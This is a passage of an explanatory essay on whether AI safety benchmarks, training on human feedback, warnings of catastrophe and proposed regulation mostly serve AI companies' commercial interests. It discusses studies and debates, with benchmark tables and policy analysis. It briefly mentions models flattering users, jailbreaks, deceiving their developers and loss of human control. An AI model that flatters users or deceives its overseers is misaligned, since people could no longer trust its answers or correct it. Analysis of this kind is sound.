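Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

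Here is an example with invented scores for five models on two capability tests and two safety tests. Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Avoids misconceptions | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.7 | 45 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 28 | −0.3 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 0.8 | 55 | 40 |
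| E | 80 | 60 | 2.2 | 70 | 60 |

Model A's rescaled scores are −1.41 for knowledge and −1.39 for maths. Because there are only two capability tests and their scores rise together, each has a weight of about 0.71, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 − 1.39), or about −2.0. On the misconceptions test, B and C swap places and the other models keep their ranks, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. On the jailbreak test, Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3. A company that replaced model B with model D could advertise a more truthful product without doing any safety research, and the product would be easier to jailbreak.

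Ren and colleagues counted a correlation below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. These were some of the results for real models, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| What the test is meant to measure | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people would like the answers | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
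| | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Ways to supervise AI that knows more than people | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
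| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests correlated highly with capability, and a test's name was a poor guide to whether it did. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, which an intelligent sociopath can also do, while MACHIAVELLI measures how a model behaves.

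The choice of scoring formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and says it is 95% sure, while another is right 60% of the time and says it is 60% sure. Both report their uncertainty accurately, so both get a perfect score of 0 on a measure called calibration error. The Brier score, another common measure where lower is better, also rewards being right, so it gives the first model about 0.05 and the second 0.24. In the 2024 study, language models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their accuracy, compared with 0.20 for calibration error. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress in honesty when its new model was only more accurate.

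The best evidence that a company has done something like this concerns BBQ, a bias test. Some of its questions leave out the facts needed to answer them, to see whether a model falls back on a stereotype. Others supply the facts, and the test's designers included these mainly for comparison. Scores on the second kind correlated with capability at 0.77, yet Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers often presented them as a measure of safety. This may have been carelessness, but it made more capable models look less biased.

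### What later studies found

The models in the 2024 study are now several generations old, and the researchers did not expect the correlations to stay the same. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, their summary of the study, notes that truthfulness scores had depended less on capability among weaker models. It predicts that sycophancy will also become more closely tied to capability, with more capable models eventually flattering their users less.

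The warning about BBQ has held up. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' ranking on BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result companies publish when they release a model.

Desai and colleagues also found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked models quite differently. The tests may be bad, or a word such as "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things. Either way, a company choosing from a dozen tests can probably find one on which its model does well, even if none of them measures capability.

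Correlations can also change a lot as researchers add models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined tests for AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that models correctly recognised correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is more than nine but still too few to make a single correlation very reliable.

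R-Judge's main score was flawed because a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models, even though it could not tell safe behaviour from unsafe.

Other recent work supports the idea that safety and capability are partly separate. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, concludes that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would have. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a reason the two can conflict. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 at almost everything, but one might judge it less safe because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not.

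### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is the standard example of safety research that also sold a product. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second rates highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. They used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easier to recognise than to define in code.

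In January 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model it had trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The small model also produced less toxic text when users asked it to be respectful. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way.

Some people in the safety community think training language models on human feedback was mainly product development. Before this training, a model tends to continue a text instead of answering it, so a request for a recipe might produce more requests for recipes. Feedback turned the model into an assistant that people would pay for, and ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the race that safety researchers feared. People also prefer clever answers, so training a model to please them partly trains it to be more capable. Ren and colleagues make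 a version of this argument, saying that "alignment", the field's word for getting AI to do what people intend, has become "business alignment", which means that the model is good at summarising documents and writing code.

The study's results give this view some support, because the models that scored best on MT-Bench were generally the more capable ones. Some of the best models without chat training still beat many that had it. Human feedback may also teach flattery, but the study does not show that it did, because sycophancy got worse with capability to nearly the same degree in models without chat training.

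The method's defenders can point out that the same training taught models to refuse requests for help making bombs. A model that ignores its instructions is useless and unsafe, so almost any method that makes AI do what people want also makes it easier to sell. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in 2023 that researchers needed to try this simple method before they could make progress on harder problems. He also thought companies would soon have found other ways to make chatbots useful. If he was right about that, the research did little to speed up the race, but it also deserves less credit for how well chatbots behave.

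In 1854 Elisha Otis stood on a hoist above a crowd in New York and had the rope cut. His safety brake caught the platform. The brake created a market for passenger lifts, and no one thinks this made it any less of a safety device. Training models on human feedback deserves similar credit for the problems it has visibly reduced, such as abusive answers. But the safety community is most worried about models whose work is too difficult for people to judge. People could not check that work the way Otis's crowd could check the brake, so training on their feedback may reward answers that merely look good.

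### When the overlap matters

Scores on a safety test can correlate highly with capability because capability itself improves behavior, or because companies have given their newest and most capable models the most safety training. A commenter on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* raised the second possibility, and one of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations do not show what caused what. The authors hope that researchers will find training methods that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability, in which case high correlations will be evidence that safety research worked.

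Researchers can separate the two explanations by testing the same model before and after applying the safety method. If the model then resists more jailbreaks but is no better at maths, the method has improved safety. Ren and colleagues like this comparison but doubt that researchers will keep using it. Early work on recognising blurred or damaged images used measures that accounted for capability, but later work drifted away from them.

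They themselves advise working on problems that bigger models will not solve. If next year's models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, a researcher who works on that problem this year gains a year at most. That year may matter a great deal when hundreds of millions of people ask this year's model for medical advice. The work is less useful to a small research group mainly worried about a future model that deceives its developers, because correcting misconceptions may do nothing to prevent deception.

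Research that only makes a model more capable has no value as safety research. It may even do harm, since in the 2024 results the rise in capability that improved truthfulness scores also came with more knowledge useful for weapons. A company can still publish such work and sell the result, but it should call it product development.

A low correlation with capability does not guarantee that a safety test is good. A test that assigned scores at random would usually have a correlation near zero, and a company that happened to score well could still advertise the result.

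## Warnings of catastrophe as advertising and distraction

Some AI companies advertise their products as safe but also warn that the same products could end humanity. Critics think these warnings are good for business for two main reasons. The warnings advertise AI, since people may assume that a machine capable of killing everyone is powerful enough to be worth paying for, and they distract people from the harm AI does now.

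A warning of catastrophe might attract investors without making anyone care less about biased hiring software, or it might get a month of news coverage without attracting any investment. Researchers have run experiments on whether such warnings distract people, but critics mostly rely on argument for the claim that they work as advertising.

### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", meaning criticism that accepts exaggerated claims about a technology's power and spreads them.

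Vinsel mainly criticized people outside the companies. Suppose a social network tells advertisers that it can make people buy anything, without having checked whether its advertisements work. A critic who believes this, also without checking, writes a frightening book about the company's power. Because the book appears hostile to the company, it seems to confirm the claim independently.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes how this kind of distraction nearly undermined the EU's AI Act. Some companies sell software that they say can read people's emotions. Early drafts of the Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, which would require such software to work extremely well. Campaigners had to get the Act to focus again on harms that can happen even if the software works badly, such as an employer rejecting a job applicant because of its results.

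The meaning of "criti-hype" has since shifted. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism" by the industry. The word originally described critics who mistakenly repeated companies' boasts, so the newer meaning adds the accusation that companies deliberately disguise boasts as confessions. Both meanings require the claims to be exaggerated, so anyone who calls a warning criti-hype is assuming that the danger is smaller than the warning suggests, and still has to show it.

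### Jacob Coxon resigns

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that the people building it "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over.

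He expected people to call this a marketing stunt and denied that it was one. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, this counts against the advertising claim, because people using fear as advertising would express more of it in public than in private. This is one man's testimony about private conversations, but several researchers still at the two companies said publicly that they shared the fear.

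Coxon also explained why people who believed this kept building. He thought many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. Those at Anthropic understood the stakes, in his account, but believed they had to build the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Paul Christiano, who had led the early work on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s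 human extinction warning*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

None of these fears was new. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball traces them to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and earlier, and wonders why a junior researcher's posts caused such a stir. He blames journalists for assuming that the people who make the technology must know best. His complaint is fair, because skill at training a model doesn't make someone good at forecasting catastrophe, though it may help them notice when a model misbehaves.

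Merchant (2026) offers another explanation in *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*. In 2023 people could dismiss AI executives as eccentric geeks. By 2026 their companies were enormously rich, the public knew more about their conduct and their data centres, and headlines about models going rogue were constant. If Merchant is right, anger about present harms helped people take a future one seriously, which is nearly the opposite of the future harm distracting them from present ones.

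Coxon's readers did not divide neatly into left and right. The socialist magazine Jacobin published three quite different articles in September. In *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), published the day Coxon resigned, Garrison Lovely accepted that AI posed existential risks and wanted to curb the industry's power. Richard Seymour dismissed the warnings in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Branko Marcetic then argued in *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people could already see the damage without waiting for a future catastrophe.

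Elsewhere on the left, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* states a conclusion that would not help a company sell its product.

The right was divided too. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) complained of "weird Bannon-to-Bernie coalitions", in which Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, was talking about an AI apocalypse alongside Sanders. Others on the right had a separate suspicion, that companies wanted rules their competitors could not meet.

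### What the warnings might sell

Seymour thinks insiders who say their work could kill everyone are also saying that it is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. He does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying.

He also thinks the danger is a fantasy. In his view, a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. He says researchers speak of its goals because this can help them predict what it will do, then forget that this was a manner of speaking and start to fear that the goals will make it deceive people and seize power. This is a good warning against loose talk, but it does little to show that AI is safe. A thermostat with a broken sensor can overheat a house without wanting to, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without wanting to win. If people can predict a model's behaviour well by describing it as having goals, they have reason to worry when they predict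 dangerous behaviour, whether or not the model really has goals.

Seymour is more convincing about how fear of AI became a reason to build it. OpenAI's founders justified the company partly by the danger of leaving AI to Google, which had recently bought the AI company DeepMind. Coxon, who disagrees with Seymour about whether the danger is real, gives a similar account of Anthropic. The belief that somebody worse will build the technology first is a reason to raise money and build quickly, and it can persuade investors even when the founders are sincere.

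Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that warnings about AI can advertise the product, "intentional or not", even when the risks are real. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, it can surely handle some emails. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were hoping for trillion-dollar share sales (OpenAI postponed its own), and investors who pay that much want to own something extraordinary.

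Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that warnings caused funding for generative AI to grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both impressed investors and frightened people.

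Serazio's own research gives another reason for doubt, because companies seem to prefer not to mention extinction in the advertisements they pay for. He studied more than seventy commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials offered help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies.

The warnings may work better as advertising to investors and governments than to ordinary software buyers. An office manager choosing software probably wants it to be safe. An investor, or a general who wants the most powerful system before a rival has it, may take danger as a sign of power, as some hot sauce buyers take a skull on the label as a sign of heat.

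One could test whether such warnings attract investment by showing investors the same pitch with and without a warning and asking how much they would invest. None of these critics has done so. Merchant says that he and others routinely accuse the industry of "doom marketing", but he also thinks the warnings may strengthen the movement against it.

Emily Bender, who co-wrote the paper behind Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to assumptions that warnings and sales pitches share. Their 2025 book *The AI Con* calls "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "boosters", who promise abundance, two sides of the same coin. They say both groups think that AI is inevitable, will be autonomous and powerful, and will turn out well if people make the right choices. This description fits some company leaders, but not Coxon, who thinks that preventing a global race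 may require a temporary ban on improving capabilities, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Bender and colleagues also quote the book's conclusion that there is little or no evidence for the doomers' scenarios. Jones likewise wrote in October 2026 that there was no evidence of AI improving itself. A month later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate is evidence for one step in the doomers' scenarios, though people still do much of the work and it is far from proof that AI will kill anyone.

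### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning about a model's hacking ability is unusually easy to check because outsiders can measure that ability, unlike the risk that AI will end humanity.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing what it called a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their software. Trump's adviser David Sacks accused the company of marketing through fear. Heidi Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer whose interview Bender and colleagues recommend, criticised its "purposely vague language".

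The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but was unsure how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

So the central warning had substance. A model that turns known flaws into working attacks is dangerous even if it finds no new ones, because many organisations are slow to fix their software. But a seven-month lead is modest for something a company calls a leap, and Epoch's doubt about the model's ability to find flaws gives some support to people who thought Anthropic had overclaimed.

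Sacks could still be right about the marketing, because a true warning can also serve as advertising. On June 9, two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A company might keep customers waiting for two months to create demand, or because it feared its model and wanted time to warn software makers and build safeguards, and its press release would be much the same in either case.

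OpenAI had done something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months for fear of misuse. GPT-2 now looks harmless, and sceptics often cite it as a false alarm. Amodei worked at OpenAI then, and according to Alexander he constantly insisted that the company's work was too dangerous to release. This suggests that he did not start giving such warnings to sell Anthropic's products, but also that he is quick to see danger.

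### Headlines and distraction

The distraction claim became prominent in 2023. That year a *Nature* editorial, discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Bristow and colleagues list copyright and surveillance among the questions companies might hope to avoid by talking about future catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

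One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

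The frightening headlines had a small effect. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, they should have lowered ratings of present harms. The results for present harms were:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
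|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Because testing that many will probably produce some low p-values by luck, they adjusted theirs upwards.

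Only one of the seven results points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This was the biggest change in the table, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The other six changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero.

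This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But the questionnaire itself may have prevented distraction, because asking about present harms reminds people of them, whereas a newspaper that runs extinction on its front page may not mention them at all. The first two experiments also had people rank risks, which forces a choice, but the main results come from ratings, and a participant can give every risk a high rating. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of coverage. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

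A newer experiment suggests that extinction is not even a very effective subject for raising concern about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages dealt with more familiar matters, such as jobs, relationships and mental health. They were looking for messages that mobilise the public and did not test whether one worry displaces another. But if talk of extinction moves people so little, it is probably a poor way to distract them.

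Their paper came out ten months before Coxon's posts. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published eight days after the posts, reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Coxon may have influenced the respondents, or they may already have held that view.

### Lawmakers and funders

People can worry about several problems at once more easily than institutions can act on them. A legislative committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation that spends a million dollars on preventing extinction cannot spend the same money on lawsuits over biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument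 by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for distraction among politicians and found little. They broke the argument down into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- More hype and investment.
- Technology executives who dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
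- Companies that steer public discussion towards the future.
- Politicians who write laws for future AI.

For each one, they asked whether it was happening, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

Their best example concerns the last effect. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models and signed several about present problems such as deepfakes. President Biden's executive order covered frontier models as well as bias, fraud and lost jobs. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, usually by playing risks down.

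These examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of harm, but they don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Newsom might have signed even more bills about deepfakes. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. They also cite steady or growing Google searches for AI ethics and continued funding for organisations that work on it, but a field's funding can continue while its share of the total falls. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That is a reason to check how he and his co-authors chose their examples, though the institute's critics have not yet offered better ones.

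A proper test of the distraction claim would compare legislatures or foundations that took up existential risk with similar ones that did not, and see what happened to their other work on AI. This comparison would be difficult, because the institutions that worry about extinction may simply be the ones that worry about AI in general.

### Alexander's three arguments

Scott Alexander published a reply to the corporate-plot stories a month after Coxon resigned. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be stupid.

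Alexander's main evidence about experts is the 2024 survey in which over half of the participants saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It is part of a series that its lead author has run four times, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 participants, between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). For a question worded almost the same as the one Alexander quotes, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

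"Over half" is therefore at least close to the top of the previous year's range. Researchers may have become more worried since, but a different question could also have produced a much lower figure. The wording also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, so the figure is not a forecast of extinction alone. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the wording of the 2023 edition and reported critics' complaint that such speculation distracts from present harms.

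Even the lower figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the danger. But they do not show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, which would require comparing the two groups. Merchant says that estimates of 10% to 25% are common among AI engineers and startup founders, well above the 2023 median, so insiders may be more worried. That would not be surprising, since some of them joined the industry because they were worried.

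Alexander also counts Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, among the unaffiliated experts, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left so that he could speak more freely. He is better evidence against the charge of advertising as someone who gave up a job, as is Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million, so it is unlikely that he was trying to advertise it.

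More recent polling supports the same conclusion. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Someone who warned of catastrophe only to attract business would be unlikely to want development slowed or stopped.

The argument about company leaders is strongest for Amodei. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, he debated strategy with Yudkowsky and others, and a 62-page record of the debate survives. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to prevent such a race. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the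 company could raise more money and win.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) similarly defends Elon Musk on the grounds that he gave $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial two years before critics accused him of using the danger to win the technical race. This defense is weaker, because Musk could already have had that motive when he gave the money.

Both arguments are about sincerity, so they do not rebut Serazio or Seymour, neither of whom accuses Coxon of lying. Amodei's early fears could even help him raise money, because an investor who thinks AI is dangerous may prefer a company whose founder has worried about it for years.

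Alexander's third argument, which does bear on whether the warnings are useful, is that telling people a product might kill everyone is an odd way to distract them from copyright claims. Swoboda and colleagues think it would also be risky for companies, because frightened politicians are likely to regulate more, including on present harms.

But the warnings could help companies without anyone planning it. Companies also do foolish things, so a plan's stupidity is only moderate evidence that nobody tried it. And the warnings may have helped companies at first and hurt them later. In 2023, when Merchant thinks people found AI executives easy to dismiss, the warnings may have impressed investors without alarming many voters. By September 2026 Amodei himself was calling for a slowdown, and Sanders was quoting the industry's fears as a reason to stop it from building.

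## Safety rules as a barrier to competitors

Warnings of catastrophe can lead to new laws, and a law that a company's rivals cannot afford to obey may be worth more to that company than any advertisement. Opponents of regulation usually mean this when they call AI safety a smokescreen.

### How a rule can keep rivals out

Suppose a law makes every AI developer write a safety plan, hire an outside tester and file reports, and that this costs $10 million a year whatever the developer's size. For three invented companies, the cost works out like this:

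| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $50 million | $600 million | $50 billion |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 20% | 1.7% | 0.02% |
| The same, if the law exempts revenue below $500 million | 0% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

Without the exemption, the small company would have to raise its prices by about a fifth to cover the cost, which would be negligible for the large one. The exemption solves that problem but leaves a milder one, since a company that grows past the line suddenly owes $10 million a year. But a company that can spend $1 billion training a frontier model can afford another 1% for compliance. A fixed cost therefore does the most damage to companies far from the frontier, which legislators can easily exempt.

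Licensing delays can hurt more serious competitors. A start-up with $60 million that spends $5 million a month will use up half its money during a six-month wait for approval, while an established company can keep selling its existing models.

Some rules are also harder to comply with for developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model therefore amounts to a ban on publishing weights, even though the rule is worded neutrally.

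Companies may also ask for permission to coordinate. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, and an exception for safety could also protect their profits.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called the alliance that can produce such rules "bootleggers and Baptists". The two groups had no need to meet, but both favored bans on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because closing the legal shops one day a week made them money.

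The Baptists in this story can be both sincere and right about alcohol. The bootleggers' influence is visible in the details of the law. A Baptist would be happy with a law against drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger needs a law against selling, and he benefits most if the police do not enforce it against him.

American air pollution law offers an example. After 1977, new coal power plants in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the East wanted scrubbers in particular, because a plant that had to install one anyway had less reason to buy western coal.

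Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's story to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to protect a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers tend to win, citing the big American banks, which he says grew even bigger under the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. He also suspects that people whose salaries or grants depend on spreading alarm about AI are bootleggers.

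Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, so he also has money at stake. One could tell the same story in reverse, with believers in free markets as the Baptists and investors as the bootleggers. Yandle's story can't show which side is right, but it suggests examining the thresholds, exemptions and definitions a company asks for, not just its general support for safety.

### Sacks against Anthropic

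Most of the dispute has been about Anthropic, which asks for regulation more often than its rivals. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

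Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic whose post had provoked the attack, found it "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his reply that the company agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53, a Californian safety law, only because Congress had failed to act. Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everybody, much as labels on food and medicine do. He also wanted to avoid the kind of restrictive reaction that he thought nuclear power had faced.

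Clark's point about nuclear power is a business reason for wanting mild rules early, so it fits the critical scholars' suspicions better than it fits Sacks's. A company that wanted rules to keep competitors out would not usually worry about those rules becoming too strict.

Sacks also overstated Anthropic's influence. American state legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many about matters such as deepfakes. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill the year before, and Anthropic had asked him to soften it.

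### A law on testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked for much more than SB 53 required. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed a law requiring that outside experts test them for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The law would let the government block a model that failed.

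Amodei said he had previously asked only for disclosure because the risks were too unclear to regulate well. Anthropic had found with its own voluntary safety policy that minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort. Anyone worried about start-ups could cite this finding against his new proposal, which would put a much longer list of requirements into law.

The list appeared in a framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay. The framework would apply only to developers that build models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to publish risk reports every six months, engage an independent evaluator, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect their models from theft.

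Several details of the framework fit badly with regulatory capture. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue. Obeying the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits, though such protection is one of the main things a large company might want from regulation. Congress could override state laws only on the specific matters it regulated, and only if its regime was at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. An agency could rate evaluators and assign good ones at random to stop companies from shopping for lenient ones.

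The exemption for small companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion in August 2026, and its threshold was less than 1% of that. Companies below the threshold hardly compete with Anthropic, so it loses little by exempting them. Its competitors for the largest customers would all have to comply, but fixed costs would give Anthropic little advantage over them. Google, for example, can pay for compliance at least as easily as Anthropic can.

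A framework also commits nobody, and the federal bill that Anthropic drafted that autumn was the compromise Mowshowitz attacked.

### Amodei's reply

The quarrel resumed in August, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not addressed it. In any case, a second-hand remark is poor evidence of a lobbying strategy.

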